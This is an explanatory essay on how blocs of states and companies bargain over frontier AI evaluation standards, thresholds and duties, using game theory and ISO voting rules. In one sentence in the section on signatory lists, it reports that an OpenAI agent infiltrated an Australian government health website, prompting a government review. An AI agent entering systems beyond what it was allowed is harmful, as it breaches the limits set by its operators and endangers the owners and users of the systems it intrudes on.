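# How bloc coalitions affect negotiation of shared AI safety and evaluation standards

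## What is being negotiated, and by which groups

Governments and AI companies are negotiating over how to test frontier models, which models should fall under special rules, and what the companies that build them must do. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Much of the bargaining takes place in groups. Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September with 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. Seven weeks later, the French president's office released the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Fewer governments signed it, but AI companies also did, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

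Both texts run together several matters that negotiators can settle separately, and often do.

### Methods, thresholds and duties

A standard is an agreed specification of how to measure, build or manage something. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade makes a similar distinction, using "standard" for voluntary specifications and "technical regulation" for compulsory ones. Politicians use the word more loosely. For example, the "AI Standards" that Australia's government plans would be compulsory, with penalties.

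Some of the bargaining is about how to evaluate AI models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. To test whether a model can break into a computer network, for instance, evaluators build a practice network, give the model tools and a time limit, decide whether to leave its safety filters on, run the attempt many times and count the successes. Each of these choices can change the result. Suppose a model has a one in five chance of succeeding on each independent attempt. An evaluator who allows one attempt will report a 20% success rate, while one who allows ten and counts the task as solved if any of them works will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A standard method would fix the number of attempts, the tools and the filters. The Paris signatories have promised a common framework of this kind. According to ABC Color's *Macron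 reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), it will concentrate on malicious use in cybersecurity and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control over AI systems.

Thresholds determine which models the rules cover. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), above which extra duties apply. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk". California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, uses 10²⁶. Engineers commonly estimate the training computation of a conventional language model as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. For a model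 with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is slightly above the EU threshold and about one-eighth of California's.

A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will exceed it. But compute is a rough guide to danger, because a smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one. The alternative is a capability threshold, which applies the duties once a model is able to do a particular thing. The September signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out, they did not specify any thresholds. A capability threshold also reopens the argument over evaluation methods, since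 only an evaluation can show that a model has crossed it, and the result may depend on whether the evaluator allowed one attempt or ten.

Duties are what a developer must do once its model is in scope. Australia offers a concrete list. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate for frontier AI companies, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note on the plan, sets out what they would have to do:

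- keep security controls in place through development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- let independent evaluators in
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish a safety and security framework
- respond as standards and rules change

Australia has a fairly full position on duties, but the government has so far given no start date and no threshold for which companies they apply to.

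### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Legislation is the most straightforward route. Under Australia's plan, a new regulator would enforce the duties with technical help from the country's AI Safety Institute. A law can also leave a standard voluntary but reward those who use it. Under the AI Act, a company whose high-risk system follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the legal requirements those standards cover. A company may use another method, but it must then demonstrate that it complies.

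Procurement enforces a standard through the government's own spending. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use products validated against a federal standard, FIPS 140, so vendors who want to sell to those agencies get their products validated. A government could likewise buy AI models only from developers that had passed an agreed test. Contracts can enforce standards between private parties. Shops that take card payments follow the card industry's data security standard mainly because their agreements with banks and card networks require it.

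Frontier AI testing in the United States is still mostly voluntary. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, lists voluntary arrangements between the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and five developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), and a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary testing framework.

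### Why parties want common standards and disagree over which

A company that sells in ten markets pays for ten rounds of testing if each market has a different test, but only one if they all accept the same test. The *five-step roadmap* notes that the ten governments don't need the same rules to produce this saving. One may require the test and another only recommend it, as long as the test is the same. The essay gives no figures for the saving. It also calls for evaluations to leave room for local languages, cultures and uses, which would make the saving smaller.

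Governments and customers want results they can compare. At present, two developers may each report a reassuring score on tests that have little in common. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the Paris signatories intend to build a public repository of non-sensitive risk assessments in one format, so that readers could compare models.

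Governments also fear being undercut. If one country requires expensive testing and its neighbour requires none, a developer can move or threaten to, which gives each government a reason to require slightly less than the next. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned of "a race to the bottom on AI safety" in remarks reported in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. It is unclear how easily developers could move, since frontier training needs chips, power and specialist staff, which are slow to relocate. A country with many customers can also apply its rules to whatever a company sells there, wherever the company trained it. The threat probably matters most to governments that have neither a large market nor a large AI industry.

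Parties that want a common standard may still disagree about whose it should be. A party may prefer any common test to a patchwork but still want the one it already runs, because the others would then pay to switch. Parties may likewise want a common threshold but prefer different figures. The developer of the 1.2 × 10²⁵ model would like California's figure to become the world's. A rival whose models exceed both thresholds may prefer the European figure, which puts the smaller firm under the same duties.

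Governments also want different things from AI. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the United States and China as competing for leadership, middle powers such as India and Brazil as having their own geopolitical ambitions, and poorer countries as mainly concerned with access to the technology. A middle power is a state with significant economic or diplomatic weight that does not lead in frontier AI. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation within alliances of like-minded states and less common ground in broader groups. Companies are also divided. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), those three companies are planning a joint standards body, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta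 would make each company responsible for the safety of its own products.

### Where the talks take place

Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, draft technical specifications in expert committees and adopt them under fixed procedures. Treaty talks, such as those that produced the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI, create obligations for the states that ratify the result. Networks of government institutes compare testing methods. They can't bind anyone, but their participants often run the tests themselves. Summits briefly bring together political leaders and company chiefs and tend to end in a declaration or a set of pledges, such as the Frontier Safety Commitments that companies made around the 2024 Seoul summit. Company bodies publish shared practices for developers, and the Frontier Model Forum is the best established of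 these bodies.

People disagree about whether this is too many forums. Kerry and colleagues think the variety is healthy because AI changes quickly, no single body understands all of it, and overlapping efforts can survive the failure of any one of them. The September signatories lean towards a more central approach and propose an institution to set standards and enable verification. Having many forums also lets a group that loses in one try again in another, though its opponents can do the same.

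Governments still make the final decisions in most of these places. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, followed AI diplomacy up to mid-2025 and concluded that companies and civil society take part widely but states keep control of the agenda, negotiation and implementation. That finding predates the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, who intend to launch their body without government oversight, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

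### The main groups

The evaluation network's membership below comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), and the Paris Call's membership from BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

| Group | Members | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 27 member states | Common AI rules for a single market, chiefly through the AI Act |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the evaluation network"; until December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US | Shared methods for measuring and evaluating advanced AI |
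| Pax Silica (launched December 2025) | The US and partner states, Japan and South Korea among them | Secure supply chains for chips and AI |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | At launch, leaders from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and the President of the European Commission | Testing before release, common standards, possibly a new international institution |
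| Paris Call (November 2026) | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies | A common framework for evaluation and risk management, and incident reporting |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA (planned; the name is provisional) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Practical benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments |

The memberships overlap a good deal. All six Paris governments except France had already signed the September call. The United States leads Pax Silica and belongs to the evaluation network, but signed neither declaration. China belongs to none of the six groups.

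### Blocs and lists of signatories

A bloc, or coalition, is a group of states or companies that agrees on a common position before a negotiation, then defends it together at some loss to its members. Coalition discipline is the degree to which members keep to that position when they could make a separate deal. For example, suppose ten states agree to insist on independent testing before any frontier model goes on sale. A developer offers one of them a large data centre if it will accept the company's own test report instead. If that government refuses, it gives up the data centre to defend the common position, and the developer learns to take the position seriously.

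By that measure, the two declarations of 2026 are lists of signatories. Neither is binding, both remain open to anyone who wants to join, and a government that ignored its commitments would lose little beyond some embarrassment. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the Paris commitments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content of the Paris text, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". The list of initial endorsers is also slightly uncertain, since Global News includes Japan and BetaKit does not.

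He may be too pessimistic about what follows a signature. Australia's prime minister signed the September call, and seven weeks later his government announced binding rules that include two of the things the call had asked for, independent evaluation and incident reporting. It would be rash to credit the call for them, though. On the same day, the government released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government health website. Piper Alderman presents this as the context for the announcement, and an incident like that could well have led to the same plan without the call.

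The European Union is much closer to being a bloc. Its members adopt shared laws under agreed voting rules, and a member that disagrees with a law cannot lawfully grant a developer an exemption from it. The evaluation network and Pax Silica are harder to classify, and SAFA does not yet exist.

The difference matters for three questions. Can a bloc shape a standard when a few companies in two countries build the most advanced models? What keeps its members together once someone offers one of them a better separate deal? How does the resulting standard differ from what the same parties would have reached by negotiating separately?

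## When acting together raises bargaining power, and when it lowers it

Whether a bloc can shape a standard depends a good deal on what its members could have got by negotiating separately. In simple cases, bargaining theory predicts that states gain by negotiating together if a powerful counterpart could replace any of them with another, but may lose if the counterpart needs every one of them.

### Choosing between two tests

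Suppose a leading AI power, P, has one method for testing frontier models and a group of states has another. Both sides gain from using the same method, but each wants it to be its own. The table shows the value of each outcome to each side in points, with P's points first.

| | Group uses P's test | Group uses its own test |
|---|---|---|
| P uses its own test | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |
| P uses the group's test | 10, 10 | 40, 60 |

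Game theorists call this the "battle of the sexes", after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. It has two obvious stable outcomes, one for each test, because once both sides use the same test, neither can gain by switching alone. Both sides are better off with either outcome than with two tests, so their shared interest in agreeing doesn't determine which test they will agree on.

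They may also fail to agree. In a third equilibrium, each side holds out for its own test with probability 5/8, unsure whether the other will give way. They end up with mismatched tests 53% of the time and average 28.75 points each, less than the 40 that either could have had by accepting the other's test.

The outcome can depend on which side commits first. If P has already written its test into contracts and can't easily switch, the group does best to adopt that test and get 40 rather than 10. A group that commits first can instead make adopting its test P's best option, which is a reason for states to settle a common position early.

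How well P does alone also matters. Suppose P has a large home market and most of the developers, so that keeping its own test while the group uses another is worth 45 to P instead of 10. P will now keep its test whatever the group does, since adopting the group's test is worth only 40. International communications followed a similar pattern. States agreed on how to divide the radio spectrum, where no state could prevent interference alone. They formed no comparable regime for satellite remote sensing, where a few states had most of the power and there were no agreed principles.

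### Splitting the gains

In the table, the two sides can only pick one test or the other. Real negotiators can also trade concessions, pay each other, or use one side's test with the other's reporting rules. The standard tool for analysing this is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It is the split that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their outside options, meaning what each would get without a deal. When the parties can divide the surplus freely, each gets its outside option plus an equal share of what is left. If a deal is worth 100, P's outside option is 20 and the other side's is 0, then 80 is left to share, so P gets 20 + 40 = 60 and the other side gets 40.

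Economists disagree about whether an outside option should count in this way. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, distinguish what a party gets while there is no agreement from what it gets by leaving for another deal. They also quote an argument by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton that a threat to leave is credible only if the party would get more by leaving than by staying. On that view, P's outside option of 20 would not affect the outcome, because P would not give up a deal worth 50 to get 20. With an outside option of 70, P would get exactly 70, whereas the equal-share formula gives it 85.

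### One leading power and three states

Now suppose P is negotiating with three states, A, B and C. A deal on a common standard is worth 100 in total, and anyone left without a deal gets 0, so the disagreement about outside options doesn't arise. The outcome depends on how many of the three states P needs.

Suppose P needs only one state, perhaps to host a data centre, and any of them would do. If A is about to get 10 and P 90, P can offer B 5 and keep 95. B accepts because 5 is better than nothing, and then C can undercut B. The bidding ends with P getting 100 and the states getting 0.

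In economics, the "core" is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by making its own deal. Here the core contains only the division that gives P all 100. P and B can produce 100 by themselves, so any division in the core must give them at least 100 between them, which leaves nothing for A or C. P and A can also produce 100 by themselves, so by the same reasoning B gets nothing.

If the three states agree beforehand to sign together or not at all, P cannot sign with one state alone. The Nash split is then 50 for P and 50 for the bloc, or about 16.7 for each state. All three must join for this to work. If A and B form a bloc without C, P can sign with C and does not need A or B. P could also try to break up a complete bloc by offering one member 20 and keeping 80, so the bloc's 50 depends on its members keeping their agreement.

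The result that separate states get zero is extreme and assumes that the three are equally good partners. In *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers*, Abreu and Manea (2024) studied a seller who bargains with one buyer at a time and can leave some buyers out. When the seller has one item and nobody minds waiting, their formula gives the seller the larger of half the highest buyer's valuation and all of the second-highest. If P is the seller, a deal with A is worth 100, and a deal with B or C is worth 80, then P gets 80 and the states get at most 20 in total. If a deal with B or C is worth only 40, threatening to switch doesn't raise P's share, and A gets 50 without any bloc. A state with something unusual to offer may therefore gain little from joining a bloc.

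### When merging costs the members

Now suppose P needs all three states, as it would if each could veto a treaty. Any of the four parties can stop the deal, so the Nash split gives each 25, or 75 for the states together. If the states merge into a single negotiator, there are only two parties, so P gets 50 and the states share the other 50. Each state's share falls from 25 to 16.7.

Players can lose bargaining power by negotiating together, a result John Harsanyi described in 1977 as the joint-bargaining paradox. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* gives an example with three players dividing a sum of money, two of whom value each extra dollar less than the one before. Those two get half the money between them if they bargain separately, but only a third if one negotiator represents them both.

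The loss arises because the merger turns three vetoes into one. Members can avoid it by coordinating while keeping their separate seats and vetoes. Imai and Watanabe had earlier shown that, for players who value every dollar equally, a coalition whose members share their winnings but still bargain individually gets the same division as no coalition. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, likewise find that a coalition is unprofitable where everyone's agreement is required but can be profitable in other situations.

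A second method provides a check on these shares. The parties arrive at the table in random order, each receives whatever its arrival adds to the total, and its share is the average of that amount over all possible orders. If P needs only one of the three states, P adds 100 unless it arrives first, so it averages 75 and the states share the other 25. *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) derives a general condition for when two players gain by merging in this kind of bargaining. The table compares the three states' combined results.

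| How many states P needs | Separately, by competition (or the Nash split if P needs all) | Separately, by average contribution | As one negotiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Two of three | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| All three | 75 | 75 | 50 |

The methods give different results for how badly separate states do when P can replace them, but in all of them merging helps the states when P needs only one and hurts them when P needs all three. In the middle row, P needs two of the three states but can do without any particular one, so under competition the states get 0. Two states acting together could block the deal, so a bloc wouldn't need to include all three.

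Most real cases are less clear-cut. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models a firm bargaining with two groups of workers. In the model, the groups form one union if the firm can replace either group with the other, and two unions if it needs both.

The same reasoning works for two states whose joint agreement is worth 100 to P. Suppose that in separate talks each state gets half of what P would lose if that state alone dropped out. If P could still get 80 with one state, it would lose 20 from either dropout, so each state gets 10. Their total is 20, compared with 50 as a bloc. If P could get only 20 with one state, it would lose 80 from either dropout, so each state gets 40. Their total is then 80, and merging would reduce it by 30. Merging makes no difference if P could get 50 with one state, because each state then adds 50 whether or not the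 other signs.

### Unequal skill and uncertain deals

These examples assume that all the negotiators are equally skilled, which is doubtful. Grennan found that differences in hospitals' bargaining ability accounted for almost 80% of the variation in the prices they paid for medical devices (cited in Muenster and Reisinger, 2026). Governments may differ at least as much, since some have large teams of AI specialists and others have very few.

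When negotiators differ in skill, each side's share is proportional to its negotiator's skill. If the bloc's negotiator has a third of P's skill, the bloc gets 25 of the 100 instead of 50. If the negotiator has three times P's skill, the bloc gets 75, which cancels the paradox. Small states thus have a further reason to pool their specialists, even where pooling their vetoes would be unwise. A state with excellent negotiators has less reason to let someone else negotiate for it. Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, found that when bargaining power is unequal, at least one of two groups of workers does better by resisting a merged union, and sometimes both do.

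The examples also assume that everyone knows what a deal is worth to everyone else, and that a worthwhile deal always goes through. *Hanging Together or Being Hung Separately* (Konrad and Cusack 2013) drops both assumptions. In its model, an outsider offers one item to each of two governments without knowing how much either values it. The two valuations are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The outsider sets its prices, and the governments can only accept or reject them.

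If the governments decide separately, the outsider asks 1/2 from each. Each accepts half the time and has an expected gain of 0.125. If they instead agree that neither will buy unless both do, both would accept a price of 1/2 only one time in four, so the outsider lowers its price to 1/3. Each government's expected gain rises to about 0.148. But both accept only four times in nine, and the total expected gain of the three parties falls from 0.75 to about 0.59.

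Vetoes explain both this result and Harsanyi's, although the two seem to contradict each other. When the two governments tie their purchases together, each gains a veto over the other's deal, whereas Harsanyi's negotiators gave up vetoes they already had.

Deals fail less often if the governments can also compensate each other, because the more eager one can pay the reluctant one to accept. The outsider asks about 0.82 for the two items together and makes the sale two times in three. Each government expects to gain about 0.137, a little less than with vetoes alone. The outsider also does better than with separate sales, expecting about 0.54 instead of 0.50.

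The benefit of linking the two decisions shrinks as the governments' valuations converge, and disappears if they are identical. Like-minded states therefore gain the least from linking, although they presumably find it easiest to form a bloc. If talks on safety standards fail, AI models may also go on sale without a common test, and people who had no part in the talks share the risk. The bargaining model does not include this risk.

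### Going ahead without the others

The analysis so far has assumed that a state that refuses a deal keeps what it had before. A strong party can change that fallback by going ahead with other partners. Gruber (1999), in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, calls this "go-it-alone power". It explains how governments can join an arrangement voluntarily while expecting to be worse off than before the arrangement existed.

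Suppose the present patchwork of tests is worth 20 to P and 40 to a bloc. A common standard would be worth 100 to the two sides together, so the equal-share formula gives P 40 and the bloc 60. Then P launches its own standard with other partners, which is worth 60 to P even if the bloc stays out. Customers start to ask for P's test, and the bloc's old arrangement becomes worthless. Bargaining now starts from 60 and 0, so the formula gives P 80 and the bloc 20. The bloc signs because 20 is better than 0, but it had 40 under the patchwork. If outside options count only when a party would use them, P gets 60 and the bloc gets 40, the same as it had under the patchwork.

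P's move works because P benefits even if nobody else follows. Gruber's *Ruling the World* applies this argument to European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (Gruber, 2004) argues that, in the monetary case, the architects of the new system could remove the old status quo from everyone else's options. *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Richard Rosecrance's review of *Ruling the World*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join such institutions but disputes the book's explanation of why institutions have multiplied and states have done less to balance against power.

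Washington may be trying something like this. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would bar governments from combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target is a Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation, but the wording could also cover a separate bloc of middle powers. Such a rule would make it harder for a government to fall back on that bloc. Reuters could not determine whether the United States would send the letter.

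### What a bloc can withhold

A bloc's leverage over another party depends on how much that party would lose if the bloc withheld something, and on whether the bloc's members could bear their own losses for longer than that party could.

Access to customers is the simplest thing for states to pool. Suppose independent testing costs a developer 25, and each of three markets earns it a profit of 10. If one state demands the test, the developer will leave that market, losing 10 to save 25. If all three demand the same test, leaving would cost 30, so the developer pays for the test and stays. Three different tests would cost 75, so it would leave. The bloc gains from both its combined size and its agreement on one test. There is some evidence that combined size can help even when the markets are unrelated. *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, by Chae and Heidhues, shows that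 two players who bargain in independent markets can increase their power by joining together, with cable television operators as the leading example.

A market gives a bloc bargaining power over a party that can proceed alone to the extent that the profit from selling there exceeds the cost of complying with its rules. The European Union has enough customers to change how large US technology companies behave, and its single-market rules let it threaten those companies with losing access to all of its members' markets at once. A bloc without common rules could pool its government purchasing instead. Brookings recommends binding, reciprocal procurement, in which governments commit to buying from suppliers across the bloc. This would also give those suppliers reliable revenue and the bloc a better alternative if negotiations fail.

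A bloc can do more damage by withholding critical inputs than a single country can. According to Brookings, Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the US technology industry with inputs including lithography systems (the machines that print circuits onto chips), optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers can turn such complementary strengths into collective bargaining power.

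The arithmetic above suggests some caution about negotiating jointly. If P needs both Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory, each government already has nearly a veto, and a single negotiator could get less for the two than they would get separately. They would do better to coordinate their demands but sign separately. Joint action does help when P could buy memory or materials from several members, because it stops P from playing one supplier off against another.

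A threat to cut off an input may also lose its force once a government carries it out. Liu gives the example of Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up domestic production. Lithography machines would be much harder to replace, but a cut-off would still encourage P to try. Brookings argues against using these positions to apply pressure, since that would invite a confrontation in which Washington could attach conditions to exports of advanced chips or use its security relationships to discourage members. Japan's Noetra project, which builds AI models for robots and industry, would be exposed to conditions on chip exports because it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

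Testing expertise is worth less to a P with capable evaluators of its own, unless foreign customers doubt those evaluators' independence. A pooled team can still help the bloc's members, because a government that understands a test is harder to mislead about its results. Legitimacy is probably the weakest of these resources. Approval from many governments may reassure foreign buyers or embarrass a company that refuses to cooperate, but P loses little without it if its customers don't care. The United States signed neither of the 2026 declarations, and the other governments' signatures gave it no new reason to comply.

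### Do the leaders need anyone's consent?

A sceptic could say that this bargaining matters little for frontier AI, because the leaders have the money to build models and can release them without asking anyone. According to Brookings, five US companies alone should spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026. The European plan for large AI computing centres comes to about €30 billion, including the private investment it hopes to attract. The US government can also control who uses the models. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and foreign governments had no veto. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

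I don't think the sceptic is wrong about training, but training is only part of the business.

 

To earn back that investment, developers need customers abroad as well as at home. Their data centres depend on imported equipment and on sites with electricity. Developers also need people to believe their safety claims, and a foreign hospital or regulator has little reason to rely on a test that the developer designed and marked itself. These needs give other governments some say over how models are sold and used in their countries, even if they have none over how the models are trained.

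Acting as a bloc adds more to some of this leverage than to the rest. Sites resemble the case where P needs one of three, because a developer that dislikes one government's conditions can often build elsewhere, and governments that agree on minimum conditions can stop it from shopping around. Equipment suppliers are harder to replace, so they gain less from acting together. P is also in a better position to wait, because withholding new machines doesn't switch off the chips already in use, and a developer can release a model at home while it argues about the terms for selling it abroad.

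Competition between the leaders helps the other states. If two leading powers offered equally good models and each wanted a deal with the same complete bloc, they would undercut each other. If the deal were worth 100 and the bloc could sign with only one of them, the core would give the whole 100 to the bloc. American and Chinese systems aren't that interchangeable. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese models with openly available weights (the trained numbers that let anyone run a model) cost very little to obtain, but that regulators may reject Chinese control of critical systems at any price. A government that could use those models for ordinary office work but not for its power grid would have a better outside option when negotiating over office work than over the grid.

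## How voting rules turn numbers into influence

In the bargaining examples, the leading power P could always refuse to sign. Many standards bodies decide by vote instead, so a powerful member can lose. How much a bloc's size helps it then depends on how many votes a text needs and who drafted the text.

### From proposal to published standard

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) runs jointly with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), it had 49 participating members, which must vote, 26 observers and more than 800 experts. In December 2020, ISO listed only 31 participating members. By 2025 the committee had published 40 standards and had 61 projects in progress, including a new series on testing AI systems. Its work moves more slowly than frontier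 AI, and one working group's plan puts a possible topic related to artificial general intelligence five or more years away.

Each country has one vote in SC 42, cast by its national standards body. In the United States that body is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, while in China it is a government agency. Governments that want to act as a bloc may therefore have to persuade their own standards bodies first, and those bodies are supposed to consider all domestic interests.

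A standard starts with a proposal, which can come from a national body, another committee or an outside organisation with "category A" liaison status. ISO's list of these organisations for SC 42 includes the European Commission, the OECD and MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. They can also send experts, but they can't vote.

Under ISO/IEC procedures (ISO/IEC, 2026), a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of the supporters must also nominate experts to do the work. Five states that agree beforehand can meet this second condition by themselves, which helps if few countries have specialists in the subject. The proposer also nominates the project leader and should supply a first draft, or at least an outline, so a bloc that arrives with a finished draft has a considerable head start.

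A working group of experts then develops the text. The members appoint the experts, who act in a personal capacity and work by consensus, so countries do not vote at this stage. A country that sends ten experts can still write more of the text than a country that sends one, unless the committee limits the number from each member.

Next, the draft goes to the whole committee for comments, usually for eight weeks. The chair then decides whether there is consensus, meaning general agreement without "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, and under the rules sustained opposition is not a veto. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote may settle the question. Any two participating members can force a discussion at a meeting by objecting to the secretariat's plan for moving the draft forward. Opponents can use delay to stop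 a project, because ISO and IEC automatically cancel any project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, and Wael Diab, an American appointee, chairs the committee until the end of 2027. Both must set national positions aside, but judging consensus still gives them some discretion that no other country's officials have at that stage.

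The draft then goes out for a 12-week vote. Every national body may take part, including those that never joined the committee. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise there may be a further six-week vote on the final text, with the same thresholds.

Voters can't use the ballot to bargain. The rules forbid a yes vote that is conditional on changes, and a no vote counts only if it comes with technical comments. Members can't vote by proxy, and they can't formally discuss a draft at official meetings while the ballot is open. A bloc therefore has to agree on its position outside those meetings, and each of its members needs a technical reason for voting no.

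### Passing a text and blocking one

A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count in either calculation.

Suppose 35 participating members vote and nobody else does. Two-thirds of 35 is 23.3, so 24 votes in favour satisfy the first test. But a quarter of 35 is 8.75, so nine votes against defeat the draft, which means it needs 27 in favour to pass. A bloc of nine can therefore block a standard by itself, but it needs 18 allies to get one adopted.

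The table gives the numbers for different decisions, assuming only participating members vote and none abstain. The last column uses SC 42's 2025 membership.

| Decision | To pass, of 35 | To block, of 35 | To pass / block, of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary committee decision (simple majority) | 18 | 18 | 25 / 25 |
| Accepting a new project (two-thirds) | 24 | 12 | 33 / 17 |
| International Standard (both tests) | 27 | 9 | 37 / 13 |
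| Technical Specification (two-thirds) | 24 | 12 | 33 / 17 |

Votes from outside the committee can change the result. If participating members split 24 to 11 in favor, nine more yes votes from other national bodies would let the draft pass, because the 11 no votes would then be exactly a quarter of the 44 cast. If they split 30 to 5, six more no votes would defeat it. Abstentions make blocking easier. If seven of the 35 participating members abstain, eight no votes are enough to block the draft.

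These numbers favour groups with many small members over a single large country. If the national bodies of all 27 EU states voted no, they would defeat any draft on which fewer than 108 bodies voted. Developing countries supply more than a third of the national bodies in SC 42. If their share of its participating members is similar, they also have more than the 13 votes needed to block a standard, but far fewer than the 37 needed to pass one.

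The committee can still publish a blocked standard as a Technical Specification, a type of document meant for subjects still under development. That takes only a two-thirds vote, so the nine members who blocked the standard would need three more to block the specification. The rules also allow competing specifications, provided they don't conflict with an existing international standard, so the bloc's veto may result in two testing methods instead of one.

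### Measuring a bloc's voting power

A member's number of votes can be a poor guide to its power. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index that applies the random-order method from the bargaining examples to voting. Voters join a proposal's supporters one at a time, and the voter whose arrival gives the proposal enough votes to pass is "pivotal". A voter's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

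Suppose a large state, L, has three votes, and A, B and C have one each. If a proposal needs four of the six votes, it can pass only with the support of L and at least one other state. L is pivotal unless it comes first, which happens in a quarter of the orders. Its index is therefore 3/4, and each small state has 1/12. If A and B agree always to vote together, they act as a single voter with two votes. The table shows the effect under three thresholds.

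| Votes needed | A and B together | L | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 1/6 → 1/6 | 3/4 → 2/3 | 1/12 → 1/6 |
| 5 of 6 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/2 → 1/2 | 1/6 → 0 |
| 6 of 6 | 1/2 → 1/3 | 1/4 → 1/3 | 1/4 → 1/3 |

With a threshold of four, A and B gain no power by merging, while C, which didn't join, benefits. With a threshold of five, they gain a good deal of power, but all of it comes from C. A proposal now passes only if both L and the new bloc support it, and their support is enough, so nobody needs C's vote any more. L, which they may have hoped to restrain, is exactly as powerful as before. If the vote must be unanimous, A and B lose power by merging, as Harsanyi's negotiators did.

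The same calculation works for the committee of 35 in which 27 votes are needed. Nine members voting separately have 9/35 of the power between them, or about 26%. If they vote as a bloc and the other 26 members remain independent, anywhere from 0 to 26 of those others may arrive before the bloc, which makes 27 equally likely cases. The bloc is pivotal when 18 or more have arrived, which happens in nine of the 27 cases, so its index is 33%. A larger bloc doesn't always gain more. Fifteen members have 43% of the power whether or not they vote together, because nine were already enough to block and 15 are still too few to pass anything.

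The index treats every order of voters as equally likely, but in practice some orders are more likely because countries with similar industries tend to agree. It also combines the power to block a proposal with the power to pass one, which are very different for a group that wants a new testing standard.

### Weighted votes in Europe and consensus at the ITU

CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies for general and electrotechnical standards, give larger countries more weight in their final votes. Germany and Malta have one vote each in SC 42, but Germany's vote counts for much more than Malta's in CEN. A bloc of small countries is therefore weaker there than in ISO, and each large country is a more valuable partner.

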